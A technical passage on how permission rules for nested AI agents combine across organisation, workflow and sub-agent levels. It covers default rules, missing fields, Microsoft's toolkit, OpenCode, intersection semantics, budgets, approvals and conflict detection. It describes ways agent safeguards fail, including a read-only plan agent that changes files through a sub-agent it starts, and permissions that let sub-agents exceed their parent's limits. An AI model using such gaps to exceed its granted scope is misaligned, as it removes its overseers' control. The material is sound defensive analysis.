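Defaults can weaken the policy even without such a setting. Under the draft, the most specific file supplies the default for the merged list, and a file that doesn't name one gets "allow". Suppose the organisation's file has a default of "deny", which stops request E. The sub-agent's author then adds a file containing only S4, a prohibition. That file is now the most specific, so the merged list's default becomes "allow". The sub-agent can now fetch the exchange rates and take any other action that no rule covers, although the author only meant to tighten the policy.

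When the engine doesn't use folders, the default comes from the first file it loads. In Microsoft's policy engine tutorial, one command loads every policy file in a directory, so the treatment of E could depend on which file loads first. A company can avoid both problems by setting the default to "deny" in every file and checking for it automatically.

If a condition refers to a field that isn't in the request, Microsoft's draft requires the engine to treat the condition as false without raising an error. The engine then handles F the same way as E, as XACML does when nobody has marked the amount as required, and a default of "allow" lets the refund through. The draft also requires the engine to deny an action when evaluation fails, but it doesn't count a missing field as a failure.

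The same requirement affects conditions that test whether two values differ. An author might try to restrict an action to the administrator's agent by denying it when `agent_id` does not equal "admin". If the request contains no `agent_id`, the condition is false and the denial doesn't apply. For refunds, the safest remedy is a rule at the lowest priority that denies every call to the refund tool. Small refunds with a valid amount match S1 first, while a call without an amount reaches the denial.

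A request without a path can lose all its inherited rules, because the engine looks for folder policies only when the request contains one. Otherwise, it uses whatever policies the program has loaded directly, and if there are none, it must default to "allow". A refund has no natural path, so the software around the agent has to supply one, such as the location of the agent's own file. Rules are also inherited from folders, not from agents, so a sub-agent whose file is in a different folder from the orchestrator's inherits the rules of its own folder, not the orchestrator's.

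Outside policy engines come last in this order. Companies can connect the toolkit to OPA or Cedar, two widely used systems for writing access rules, but the toolkit's engine consults them only when none of its own rules match. If the organisation writes O1 in Cedar and the sub-agent's author writes S3 in the toolkit's format, S3 matches first and the engine never consults Cedar. If an outside engine returns an error, the toolkit's engine skips it and tries the next, then falls back on the default. Elsewhere in the draft, Microsoft requires the request to be denied when communication with an outside engine fails. The two instructions are consistent only if a reported error and a failed connection count as different events, and these may be hard to tell apart during an outage.

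### What the code and the later versions do

Code may differ from its specification. In release 3.2.2 of the toolkit's Rust version, an older release, Microsoft's *policy.rs* contains a comment that rules with higher priority come first. But the function that checks an action goes through the rules in file order, regardless of priority. Priority affects only a separate function that resolves conflicts between answers. A ban with priority 1,000 at the bottom of the file would still come last in the check.

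In that release, a limit on how often an agent may act also works as a permission. If a rule limits refunds to three a minute, the function returns "allow" for each refund within the limit and stops, so it never checks those refunds against a ban further down the file. This mistake is easy to make under first-applicable because a rule meant only to restrict must still return something when its limit isn't exceeded. It should return "not applicable" so that the function continues to the later rules.

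Microsoft has since rebuilt this part of the toolkit. *agt-policies*, a Python package for the new version, lists a guarantee that a child's permission can't override a parent's denial when their conditions overlap. This covers the `dev-delete` example because it compares what the rules match instead of their names. The package also has an "escalate" answer, which sends the action to a person or system for approval and blocks it if none is available. The May draft's rules have no equivalent, so W1 couldn't be an ordinary rule there.

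The first alpha release of agt-policies appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 2 June, less than three weeks after the draft (PyPI, 2026). Its underlying decision engine is a public preview, and Microsoft warns in its *Agent Control Specification* that details may change before general release. Microsoft also still advertises priorities and four ways of resolving conflicts for version 4.0.0 of its .NET package. Two teams in one company could therefore both use "the Microsoft toolkit" and get different results.

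An engineer can test the `dev-delete` example by putting a denial at 200 in a parent folder and a permission at 300, under another name, in a child folder, then attempting the action. A second attempt with a required field missing will show how the installed version handles F.

The toolkit also has a control for sub-agents that doesn't depend on the folder merge. In the process Microsoft (2026) describes, an orchestrator declares what it intends to do and its sub-agents inherit a narrower scope, so they can't exceed their parent's permissions. This control protects only companies that have set it up.

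### OpenCode and the editor that could not edit

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, applies the last rule that matches. In an example from OpenCode's *Permissions*, the first rule requires approval before every shell command, the next two allow `git status` and `git diff`, and the last denies `git push`. If one operation touches several files, OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each file and then applies deny-overrides to the results. A change to one permitted file and one forbidden file therefore fails.

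In May 2026, contributors disagreed about what a sub-agent should inherit under this algorithm. OrShmuel22 (2026), in *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny*, explained that OpenCode always copied a parent's denials of editing into the sub-agent's session. Because the last matching rule wins, the copied denial overrode the sub-agent's own permission to edit. An orchestrator that could plan but not edit could start an editor sub-agent, but that sub-agent couldn't edit either. OrShmuel22 proposed letting a sub-agent's explicit permission override the parent's denial.

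The argument for inheritance comes from OpenCode's plan mode, in which an agent studies a project without changing it. A test for OpenCode issue 26514 reproduces a case where, without an inherited denial, the plan agent can't edit files but can start a general-purpose sub-agent that can. A user who chose a read-only mode may then find that files have changed. The test's author treats this as a security bypass and expects the sub-agent to be read-only too.

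Both sides have a good case, because a rule that denies editing can mean either that this agent should leave editing to others or that nothing should be edited during the session. Giving the work to an editor sub-agent respects the first meaning, a division of labour, but breaks the second, a safety limit. You can't tell which is meant from the rule's text or its place in the list. OrShmuel22's proposal uses the sub-agent's explicit permission as a clue. This would let the editor work, while a general-purpose sub-agent with no explicit permission could remain blocked. But a plan agent could still change files by choosing a sub-agent that has explicit permission. A better solution is for whoever writes a denial to state whether it covers one agent or also every agent below it.

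According to OpenCode's current documentation, a custom sub-agent uses its own permissions, "not a subset of its parent's permissions". OpenCode puts the rules for all agents first and adds each agent's own rules after them, which has the same effect as checking the child's rules first. A sub-agent whose final rule allows every shell command can therefore run `git push`, even if the general rules deny it.

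To stop this, OpenCode has a separate layer called policies, which it checks after the ordinary rules and any approvals the user has saved. A policy can turn "allow" or "ask" into "deny" but can never grant permission. Policies that an organisation manages centrally also override a project's configuration. This puts the ordered list of rules inside a deny-overrides layer, so local authors can write exceptions within limits they can't change. If the company put O1 in this layer, S3 would have no effect, but S2 could still override W2 in the ordered list.

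OpenCode could not express some of the nine rules. For tools from outside servers, it matches only the tool's name, not the details of the call. A rule could cover the refund tool but couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one, so the refund service would have to enforce O2 itself. OpenCode's stated default is to ask when no rule matches, but every agent starts with a rule that allows everything, so the default never applies. Request E would go ahead unless someone added a rule for fetching web pages.

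Under the documented rules, the user has to solve the plan-mode problem, at least for custom sub-agents. Starting a sub-agent has its own permission in OpenCode, so the user can forbid the plan agent from starting any sub-agent that edits. The user should also restrict shell commands, because the plan agent's built-in rules deny edits outside one folder but don't deny shell commands, which can change files without using the edit tool.

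## Requiring permission at every level, and combining limits and approvals

Every algorithm so far allows an action if one rule permits it and no stronger rule opposes it, so a sub-agent's author can grant web access that no higher level considered. Intersection prevents this by allowing an action only if every level allows it. A level with no rule about the action therefore blocks it.

### How intersection treats silence

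The software first combines the rules within each level, for example by deny-overrides, to get one result each for the organisation, the workflow and the sub-agent. If any result is "deny" or "not applicable", the software blocks the action. If all three are "allow", the action goes ahead. If at least one is "ask" and the rest are "allow", the action needs approval, because an ask rule here grants permission on the condition that someone approves.

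With *A*ᵢ again standing for the requests that level *i* allows and *D*ᵢ for those it denies, and leaving aside approvals and failures, the sub-agent may do

(*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ) \ (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ).

Deny-overrides subtracts the same denials but starts from everything that at least one level allows. Under intersection, adding a level can only shrink the starting set, so a child can't gain authority that its parent lacks.

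Unlike deny-overrides, intersection also requires the software to keep the levels apart, because it has to know whose permission each rule represents.

### The six requests

Read strictly, intersection refuses all six requests. O1 and O2 are both prohibitions, so the organisation's policy never returns "allow". The organisation needs a list of permissions, such as:

**O3: allow refunds, deleting files and reading ledgers.**

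The table includes O3, keeps the original W2, and assumes that the refund rules mark the amount as required.

| Request | Organisation | Workflow | Sub-agent | Result | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | Deny | Not applicable | Allow | Deny | Deny |
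| D: read the payroll ledger | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| E: fetch exchange rates | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Deny | Refuse until someone has looked |
| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Refused | Refuse until someone has looked |

Only B is wrong, as under deny-overrides, but fixing it takes more work. If the workflow's author only narrows W2 to exclude scratch folders, the workflow has no rule about the deletion, and intersection still blocks it. The author also has to add a rule that permits the deletion.

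A seventh request, for a $40 refund, exposes a worse gap. O3 and S1 both return "allow", but W1 covers only refunds above $100, so the workflow returns "not applicable" and the refund fails. The company would approve $250 refunds but refuse $40 ones. The workflow needs another rule, W4, which allows refunds up to $100.

Intersection handles missing facts better than deny-overrides does. Suppose nobody has marked the amount as required, and the sub-agent's author has carelessly written "allow refunds" with no limit. Under deny-overrides, that one rule let F through. Under intersection, F is blocked at the workflow level because W4 doesn't match a refund without an amount. F would go through only if all three levels had a permission that ignores the amount.

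### Writing "both must permit" in XACML

The standard algorithms don't include this idea, which is odd given how simple it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Access Control Policy Combining*, observed that permitting a request only when both policies permit it is a common strategy, but that policy authors cannot specify it in XACML 2.0.

No standard combining algorithm requires permission at every level when used alone, but a policy author can get this effect by nesting them. The author first puts a catch-all denial after each level's policy and combines the two with first-applicable, which turns "not applicable" into "deny". The author then combines the levels with deny-overrides. In XACML 3.0, deny-unless-permit can do the conversion instead, as long as it is applied to each level's combined result and not to the separate rules.

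Li and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of agreement. Weak consensus permits a request if some policy permits it and none denies it. Strong consensus permits it only if all policies permit it, and reports a conflict unless they all agree. If S1 allows a refund and the other levels have no rule for it, weak consensus permits the refund and strong consensus reports a conflict. A product description that mentions "agreement between levels" could refer to either kind, so a reader would need to ask which one the product uses.

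They propose a language, PCL, that can define an algorithm by counting answers. If #P, #D, #NA and #IN are the numbers of policies that return permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate, intersection permits a request when

#P > 0 and #D = #NA = #IN = 0.

When a permission fails to evaluate, PCL computes the result twice, once treating the permission as "permit" and once as "not applicable". Under deny-overrides, the failure doesn't change the result if another rule permits the action. Under intersection, the two results differ, so one unreachable database at any level can stop the action.

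### MAPL: intersect, unite, take the tightest

Rajagopalan and Rao built their policy language MAPL, published in February 2026, around intersection. A MAPL policy is a triple *P* = (*R*, *D*, *C*), where *R* is the set of allowed resources, *D* the set of denied resources and *C* the constraints on how an agent may use them. Constraints can limit a call's parameters or require attestations, which are signed statements that an earlier step has happened. Two policies combine into (*R*′, *D*′, *C*′), where

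- *R*′ = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂
- *D*′ = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂
- *C*′ = MostRestrictive(*C*₁, *C*₂).

MostRestrictive takes the lower of two numeric limits, keeps only the values that both policies allow, and requires every attestation that either policy requires. A policy permits an operation if the operation's resource is in *R* and not in *D*, and the operation satisfies *C*. π(*P*) is the set of operations that *P* permits.

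Rajagopalan and Rao state three theorems about a chain of policies *P*₀, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ:

1. Monotonic restriction: adding a policy to the chain never enlarges π. Each step can only shrink *R* and enlarge *D*, so the new set of permitted operations lies inside the old one, and induction extends this to the whole chain.
2. Transitive denial: if any policy denies a resource, the combined policy denies it. The combined *D* is a union, so nothing drops out of it.
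3. No privilege escalation: if the base policy *P*₀ denies a resource, no later policy can restore access. This is the second theorem applied to *P*₀.

The second and third theorems also hold for deny-overrides, which keeps every denial. Only the first theorem depends on intersection, because under deny-overrides a new level can add permissions.

The first theorem also depends on *C*, which the proof sketch leaves out. Taking the lower number tightens a maximum but loosens a minimum. If the organisation requires at least 24 hours between refunds to one customer and the sub-agent's policy requires at least one hour, the lower number is one hour, so the combined policy would permit refunds that the organisation's policy forbids. A system that combines numbers this way has to record whether each is a maximum or a minimum.

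The theorems also show why MAPL bans overrides. An override would either restore a resource that a parent left out of *R* or remove one from *D*, and the induction would fail at that step.

The theorems don't cover missing policies. According to Rajagopalan and Rao, an absent policy "contributes no constraints", which lets a company start a new sub-agent before anyone has written a policy for it. But it also means that an organisation policy that doesn't mention web access blocks request E, while a missing organisation policy blocks nothing. If the organisation's file fails to load, O1 and O2 no longer apply, and request C is blocked only if the workflow's policy doesn't list customer records. By the first theorem, removing a policy from the chain either leaves permissions the same or widens them.

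The enforcement point should therefore have a list of the policies required for each agent, and refuse all of that agent's actions if any are missing. A level with nothing to add can have a policy that explicitly adds nothing.

Muruaga combines authority in much the same way. An agent may use only the resources, action types and data classes that every level permits, and it must follow every level's bans on combinations of actions, such as reading a customer file and then sending an email. MAPL's lists of resources can't easily express such bans, because each action is acceptable on its own.

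### Caps and budgets

When several levels cap the size of a single action, the lowest cap applies. O2 stops refunds above $500 and S1 allows them up to $300, so the sub-agent can refund at most $300. If the sub-agent's author raises the cap in S1 to $800, the limit becomes $500.

Checking that no agent's limit exceeds its parent's doesn't cap the total. Suppose the orchestrator may refund $1,000 a day and passes the same limit to five sub-agents. All five pass the check, but together they can refund $5,000 a day. If each starts five children with the same limit, those 25 agents can refund $25,000 a day.

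Tokens that carry a budget can have this gap too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the budget in an *AIP* token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so other software has to add up the spending. Muruaga starts each child's usage count at the amount its parent has already used, which prevents a chain of agents from resetting its budget. But the proof covers one chain at a time, so by itself it doesn't establish a limit on what siblings spend together.

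One remedy is to split the total. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. The parent can divide the money equally, in proportion to the expected work, or after considering each child's request. It normally holds back 10–15% for coordination and surprises, and unused money returns to a shared pool. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts the parent's own costs against the total, and checks the whole tree before the first model call.

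Splitting a budget can leave money unused when the shares are small. With a 10% reserve, an equal split of $1,000 gives each of five sub-agents $180. None of them can pay the $250 refund in request A, even when the whole budget is unspent.

*Agent Contracts* reports an experiment in which three agents researched 50 topics and the allocations never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A model call's token count is known only after the call finishes, so a single call can exceed the limit. Refunds are easier to control because the amount is known before the money moves.

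The alternative is to have every sub-agent draw on one central balance. The $250 refund then succeeds as long as $250 remains. But the software has to check the balance and deduct the money in one step. Otherwise two sub-agents can both see $300 left and both pay $250. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of error with sub-agents sharing a budget. A carelessly written counter let them overspend in all 30 runs, while a properly locked one never did.

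Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports on agent software. Of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue, which includes missing features and requests, 11 involve delegation to several agents. The problem recurs, but Khan searched for failures, so we can't tell from these numbers how common it is.

A system can use both methods. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, a sub-agent's limit comes out of the parent's remaining budget, and the system also deducts each payment from the parent's balance. A whole branch of the tree therefore can't spend more than the limit of the agent at its top.

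Even a correctly split budget can be overspent when a message goes missing. In an example adapted from Zhu and Wang, the orchestrator gives two sub-agents $250 each. The second pays out its share. The first sends a $250 refund, but the payment service's reply never arrives. The orchestrator assumes that the refund failed and gives the $250 to the second sub-agent, which spends it. Then the first refund goes through, and the customers have received $750 from a budget of $500.

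Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If that can never be confirmed, the system writes the money off instead of releasing it. Holding money this way can leave part of a budget idle for a while, which is usually better than paying twice. They also show that a sub-agent cut off from the central balance can safely spend only money that the system set aside for it beforehand. A company whose agents must keep working through network failures therefore needs to split some of its budget among them in advance.

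### Approvals and duties

Required approvals accumulate. Suppose W1 requires a billing supervisor's approval, and the organisation adds a rule that the fraud team must approve refunds above $200. The $250 refund then needs both approvals. If the system records only that someone approved, the supervisor's approval could satisfy the fraud team's rule, so the system should record which rule each approval satisfies. MAPL correctly requires the union of the attestations.

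*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for turning legal and company obligations into runtime checks, also requires every relevant person's authority by default. The designer has to declare explicitly when any one of several people is enough, such as any senior doctor in an emergency.

In *AESP*, review requests always go to the human at the top, and a parent agent cannot approve a sub-agent's request. Without such a rule, an attacker who controlled the orchestrator could make it approve anything its sub-agents requested.

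Each extra approval adds delay, and a person may answer too late. Besanson therefore gives each escalated action a time limit based on how long it remains reversible. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the action.

Duties are harder to combine than approvals, because two duties can be impossible to carry out together. Suppose the workflow requires a log of the full customer message behind each refund, while the organisation forbids storing card numbers. If a customer includes a card number in a complaint, both levels allow the refund, but the enforcement point can't log the full message without storing the card number.

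Li and colleagues describe three ways to combine the obligations of two policies that give the same decision: keep both sets, keep the first, or keep either one. When every policy must agree, they recommend keeping both, since each policy contributed to the decision. But their method doesn't examine what an obligation requires, so it would pass on both logging instructions without detecting the conflict.

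Under Besanson's rules, either the designers must settle such a conflict in advance or the system must escalate it to a person. A language model may not negotiate a solution while the agents run, because nobody could audit the result. Here the two authors could agree to log the message with card numbers removed. Until they agree, the refund should wait.

### Rules that a sub-agent can't evaluate

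SARC, which Besanson published in May 2026, has three kinds of constraint. A hard constraint forbids an action, a soft constraint penalizes it, and an escalation constraint sends it to a person. Besanson combines each kind differently across agents.

An action may proceed only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it, a rule known as deny-overrides. Authority is determined separately. The acting agent has only the authority shared by every party in the chain from the original user to itself, and if they share none, the workflow stops.

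When soft constraints overlap, the system applies the highest penalty instead of adding the penalties up. If the organisation sets a penalty of 5 for late refunds and the workflow sets one of 8, the total is 8. This avoids counting one regulation twice when two agents cite it, but it undercounts when the two penalties have unrelated reasons.

A sub-agent inherits its parent's constraints, but it may lack the facts to apply one. Suppose the organisation forbids refunds to customers under fraud investigation, and only the orchestrator can see the list of investigations. If level *i* declares a constraint and level *j* is about to act, the system evaluates it at level

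*j*′ = max{*k* : *i* ≤ *k* ≤ *j* and level *k* can evaluate the constraint}.

The system checks each constraint at the level closest to the action that has the necessary facts, so that those facts are as current as possible. When the orchestrator has to do the check, it applies hard and escalation constraints before it hands over the work, and soft constraints after the sub-agent returns. If no suitable level can evaluate a constraint in the time available, the system escalates it.

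The formula works only if the level that declared the constraint can evaluate it, which it may not be able to do. If the sub-agent picks the customer while working through a batch of complaints, the orchestrator can't identify the customer when it delegates, and the sub-agent has no information about who is under investigation. A better design lets the enforcement point read the customer from the refund call and check the investigation list itself.

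Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. No order broke the hard constraint under SARC or under two simpler designs. Breaches of a soft spending limit fell from about 937 per run with a standard policy engine to 99 with SARC. Besanson attributes this drop to a rule that slowed spending after a breach, which the standard engine could also have used. The task involved only one purchasing agent, so the results provide little evidence about combining rules across levels.

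### The cost of asking every level

Rajagopalan and Rao report that computing the intersection of three to five levels of policy takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the work falls to the people who maintain the lists.

Each level must list everything the task needs, so a new tool needs an entry at every level before anyone can use it. This can easily go wrong. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's own examples, a company's base policy allows tools and language models. The finance department's policy extends it and allows financial data. The two lists have nothing in common, so the department can do nothing under a literal intersection.

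They estimate that *M* users and *N* resources require about log *M* + *N* policies, instead of *M* × *N* separate rules. But log *M* counts the levels above one user, not the policies the company has to maintain. With 4,096 agents in groups of 16, each agent inherits from three levels, but those levels contain 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 groups. If every group has its own policy, the company has to maintain 273 group policies, which is still far fewer than a separate rule for each pair of agent and resource.

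The set of useful permissions also shrinks with each added level, as it does under deny-overrides, but probably faster. Under deny-overrides, only a mistaken prohibition blocks useful work. When every level must grant permission, a forgotten entry blocks it too, and people probably forget entries more often than they write mistaken prohibitions. As a hypothetical example, if each level's list independently omitted 10% of the actions a task needs, three levels would leave 73% of those actions available and five would leave 59%.

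Policy authors who tire of listing each permission will use wildcards. An organisation that allows "all tools" has permitted every tool without anyone having considered any of them. Its level then restricts agents only through its prohibitions, as it would under deny-overrides.

A company can limit the work by requiring permission at every level only for actions that move money, send data outside the company or delete records. For all other actions, it can use deny-overrides with a default of "deny". The log should name each level that had no matching rule, because otherwise an engineer investigating the failed $40 refund would find no prohibition that explains it.

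## Finding conflicts before the agents run

An engineer who finds a missing or shadowed rule by reading the log finds it only after a task has failed or a record has left the company. Most of these problems exist in the rules before any agent starts. Software can compare the rules from every level and list the requests on which they disagree, so a person can decide which disagreements need fixing.

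The work has six steps:

1. Collect every rule that reaches each sub-agent.
2. Translate the rules into one form, with separate fields for the agent, action, target, condition and answer.
3. Search for requests that get different answers from different rules, and for requests that no rule covers.
4. Sort the disagreements into intended exceptions and mistakes.
5. Repair the mistakes, with the agreement of whoever owns each rule.
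6. Repeat after every change to a rule, a tool or the tree of agents.

Translating the rules is often the tedious part of finding conflicts. O1 may be written in Cedar, W2 may be a pattern in a settings file, and S1 may be a few lines of a script. Someone has to put all three into the same fields before any tool can compare them.

The search also needs to record answers in a way that makes disagreements easy to spot. Ramli and colleagues write each XACML answer as two numbers, the first for deny and the second for permit. A denial is [1, 0], a permission is [0, 1] and "not applicable" is [0, 0]. A rule that fails to evaluate gets ½ instead of 1, so O2 gives [½, 0] when the amount is missing. To combine several answers, the software takes the larger number in each position. For request B, W2 gives [1, 0] and S2 gives [0, 1], so the combination is [1, 1]. If both numbers are above zero, the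 rules disagree, or might have disagreed if every rule had evaluated successfully. An agent system would need a third number for "ask".

### The nine rules, pair by pair

Nine rules make 36 pairs. In 30 of these, the two rules concern different actions, so no request can match both. O2 and S1 both concern refunds, but O2 applies only above $500 and S1 only up to $300, so they can't both match either. The other five pairs overlap, and the two rules in each lead to different decisions.

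| Pair | Requests that match both | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 and S3 | Sending customer records to the analytics firm | Deny, allow | Mistake: S3's author can't release these records |
| O2 and W1 | Refunds above $500 | Deny, ask | Intended: a limit above a checkpoint |
| W1 and S1 | Refunds above $100 and up to $300 | Ask, allow | Intended: the workflow adds a check |
| W2 and S2 | Deleting files in the scratch folder | Deny, allow | Reasonable exception that W2 blocks |
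| W3 and S4 | Reading the payroll ledger | Allow, deny | Intended: the sub-agent gives up access |

The combining algorithm determines which pairs need a repair. Under deny-overrides, only W2 and S2 produce a decision that the company doesn't want. Under permit-overrides, the other four do. A tool that reports overlaps without accounting for the algorithm can't distinguish harmless pairs from dangerous ones.

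The company uses deny-overrides, so it narrows W2 as before. It also deletes S3, which has no effect now but would release customer records if someone later changed the algorithm. A second search then finds three pairs, all intended. The company should save these as accepted, with the exact wording of each rule, so that the next search reports only new pairs. If the sub-agent's author later widens S2 to "allow deleting files", S2 will overlap with the narrowed W2 and the pair will reappear.

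### Requests on which no two rules disagree

A search for conflicting pairs can't find request E, because no rule matches it. To find such gaps, the software can compare the sub-agent's tools with its rules. If the sub-agent has a tool for fetching web pages and no rule mentions it, somebody should write one.

The three refund rules have a less obvious gap. Their results change only at $100, $300 and $500, so five cases cover every possible refund. The table again holds only if the rules mark the amount as required.

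| Refund | Answers | Result under deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | S1 allow | Allow |
| Above $100, up to $300 | W1 ask, S1 allow | Ask |
| Above $300, up to $500 | W1 ask | Ask |
| Above $500 | O2 deny, W1 ask | Deny |
| Amount missing | O2, W1 and S1 all fail | Indeterminate |

In the third row, a person could approve a $400 refund even if S1's author meant $300 as a cap. Only W1 matches that refund, so there is no disagreement to report. If the author wants a cap, the sub-agent's policy needs another rule, "deny refunds above $300".

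Splitting the requests wherever a rule's result can change makes an exhaustive search possible. All the amounts in one row get the same result, so the software doesn't have to try every amount between one cent and a million dollars.

### Overlaps that are conflicts, and overlaps that are not

This approach grew out of research on managing large distributed systems. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993) suggested ways to prevent and resolve conflicts between management policies, and *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) described a tool for analysing them. The policies in this research apply to domains, which are groups of objects such as users or devices, and they can conflict wherever two domains overlap.

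Lupu and Sloman separate authorisations, which state what someone may or may not do, from obligations, which state what someone must or must not do. *Modality Conflicts*, a slide from Imperial College London's computing department, lists three combinations that can conflict:

- an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it
- a permission to do something and a prohibition on doing it
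- an obligation to do something and a prohibition on doing it.

An obligation to refrain from a permitted action causes no conflict, because the agent can satisfy both policies by not taking that action. The software finds the three combinations by checking whether the policies' subjects, targets and actions overlap. This check doesn't require information about what the policies are for.

That makes the search simple but limits what it can find. In the earlier example, the workflow requires a log of each customer's full message, while the organisation forbids storing card numbers. This is a conflict of the third kind, but comparing the rules' targets finds no overlap because one rule mentions messages and the other mentions card numbers. Someone has to tell the software that a message may contain a card number.

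An obligation can also fail without any explicit prohibition. Baracaldo notes that a process may lack the privileges it needs to carry out an obligation. Suppose the workflow requires the refund sub-agent to notify the fraud team, but no rule allows the sub-agent to send messages. If the system refuses actions by default, the sub-agent can't comply. The search should therefore check that some rule permits each required action.

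Other conflicts involve two actions that are each acceptable alone. Another Imperial College slide, *Meta-Policies*, gives the example of a rule that the same person may not both approve a payment and sign the cheque. An overlap search would not find this conflict, because approving and signing are different actions. The slide's solution is a policy about policies, which specifies the permissions that nobody may hold together. For the refund workflow, it could state that no agent may both request a refund and approve it.

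### Using precedence to shorten the list

Lupu and Sloman argue that preventing every overlap is neither possible nor desirable. Their tool therefore uses precedence to select the overlaps a person needs to see. If a precedence rule already resolves an overlap the way the company wants, the tool can leave it out of the report.

*Precedence*, from the same set of slides, compares two such rules. Giving priority to prohibitions is necessary for withdrawing access, but it doesn't allow a permission to act as an exception. Giving priority to the more specific policy allows exceptions and may be more intuitive.

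Working out which rule is more specific is harder when an agent can belong to several groups. *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) gives an example with six policies about printers in a university department. A PhD student wants to use a colour printer. One policy lets everyone in the department use every printer, another bars students from colour printers, and a third makes an exception for PhD students. The student also belongs to a research group with its own policies, and the printer belongs to two domains.

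Four routes therefore lead through the domains from the student to the printer. On each route, the most specific policy applies, except that a policy an administrator has marked "final" overrides ordinary ones. The system refuses the request if any route ends in a refusal. Here all four end in permission, so the student can print.

Among final policies, the most general one wins. If the company marked O1, O2 and W1 as final, it would get the same decisions on A to D as the hand-made order in the section on first-applicable. It would also deny a $600 refund, because O2 comes from a higher level than W1.

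Dong and colleagues measure specificity by counting the steps through the domains from the subject to the target. Adding a domain in the middle of the tree can therefore change which of two policies is closer and reverse a decision, even if nobody has edited a rule. A company that uses this kind of precedence has to repeat the search for conflicts after it reorganises its agents.

### What firewall research found

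Firewalls are the best-measured parallel. They too have long lists of rules written by different authors. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines five anomalies that can occur within a single list where the first matching rule decides. The examples below put the parent's rules first.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
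|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with a different answer matches everything that the later rule matches | W2, then S2 |
| Generalisation | A later rule with a different answer matches everything that the earlier rule matches, and more | O2, then W1 |
| Correlation | The answers differ, and each rule matches some of the other's requests but not all | "Deny refunds to new customers" and "allow refunds up to $300" |
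| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change no decision | A copy of O1 in the sub-agent's policy |
| Irrelevance | The rule can't match anything that passes through this point | A refund rule for an agent without the refund tool |

They treat shadowing and redundancy as errors but correlation and generalisation only as warnings, since people often deliberately write a general rule after a narrow exception. The ranges in W1 and S1 partly overlap, so the software would first split both rules where they overlap, and then report that W1 shadows the part of S1 between $100 and $300.

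The tool stores the rules as a tree. Each level represents one field, such as the source address, and each branch represents a value of that field. Two rules whose paths coincide may conflict, and their order and actions determine the type of anomaly.

The definitions compare two rules at a time, so they can miss a problem involving three. Suppose a list denies refunds on business accounts, requires approval for refunds on personal accounts, and then allows refunds on all accounts. If every account is either business or personal, the third rule never applies. Comparing pairs misses this because neither of the first two rules covers the third alone, and it gives only two mild warnings about generalisation. To catch the problem, the software has to remove from the later rule every case that the earlier rules cover, then check whether any cases are left.

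Al-Shaer and colleagues also looked at traffic that passes through several firewalls. Every firewall on the path has to let it through, much as every level has to permit an action under intersection. They call it shadowing when an earlier firewall blocks traffic that a later one accepts, and spuriousness when an earlier firewall accepts traffic that a later one blocks. Spurious traffic crosses part of the network before it is blocked, which makes the network more vulnerable to attacks that overwhelm it with traffic.

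For agents, the second case is usually fine. W3 allows reading payroll and S4 forbids it, which is what the company wants. An unmodified firewall tool would report S4 as a fault.

The tool's advice on where to insert a new rule would be more dangerous. The tool places the new rule before any broader rule and after any narrower one, on the assumption that narrower rules are intended exceptions. This would put S3 before O1 and release the customer records. The assumption may suit a firewall that one team manages, but in a tree of agents, a narrow rule may come from someone with no right to make an exception.

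To find out how often people make such mistakes, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy. The exercises needed about 40 rules for a single firewall and 90 for a network with three. The table shows anomalies as a share of all rules.

| Administrators | Single firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
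| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

The experts' rate of anomalies was more than twice as high when the rules were spread over three places, although twelve people are too few for precise estimates and many of the anomalies were redundant rules, which don't change any decision. Rules for nested agents are spread out in the same way, and their authors often don't know each other.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. On a 400 MHz computer, checking 90 rules in one firewall took at most 240 milliseconds. Checking a network with 13 firewalls took up to three minutes, because the software had to check every path between 27 parts of the network. Storing and reusing partial results cut the time by 60–90% in the larger tests. A tree of agents needs fewer checks, because each agent inherits rules only from the levels above it, which leaves one chain to check per agent instead of one per pair of agents.

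The tool reports problems but leaves repairs to the administrator, who may have a good reason for an odd rule, such as blocking some traffic temporarily. Removing every conflict may not be realistic. *FAME*, a paper on managing firewall anomalies, points out that a policy may have thousands of entangled rules and several administrators. A company with a long report should start with pairs where a lower level's permission overrides a higher level's prohibition.

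### Testing whether one policy is looser than another

Many decisions about nested agents depend on comparing two policies. An engineer may want to know whether a sub-agent's policy allows anything its parent's does not, or whether a new version of a policy allows something the old one prohibited.

Policy *X* is no looser than policy *Y* if there is no request that *X* allows and *Y* refuses. Writing Allowed(*X*) for the set of requests that *X* allows, the condition is

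Allowed(*X*) \ Allowed(*Y*) = ∅.

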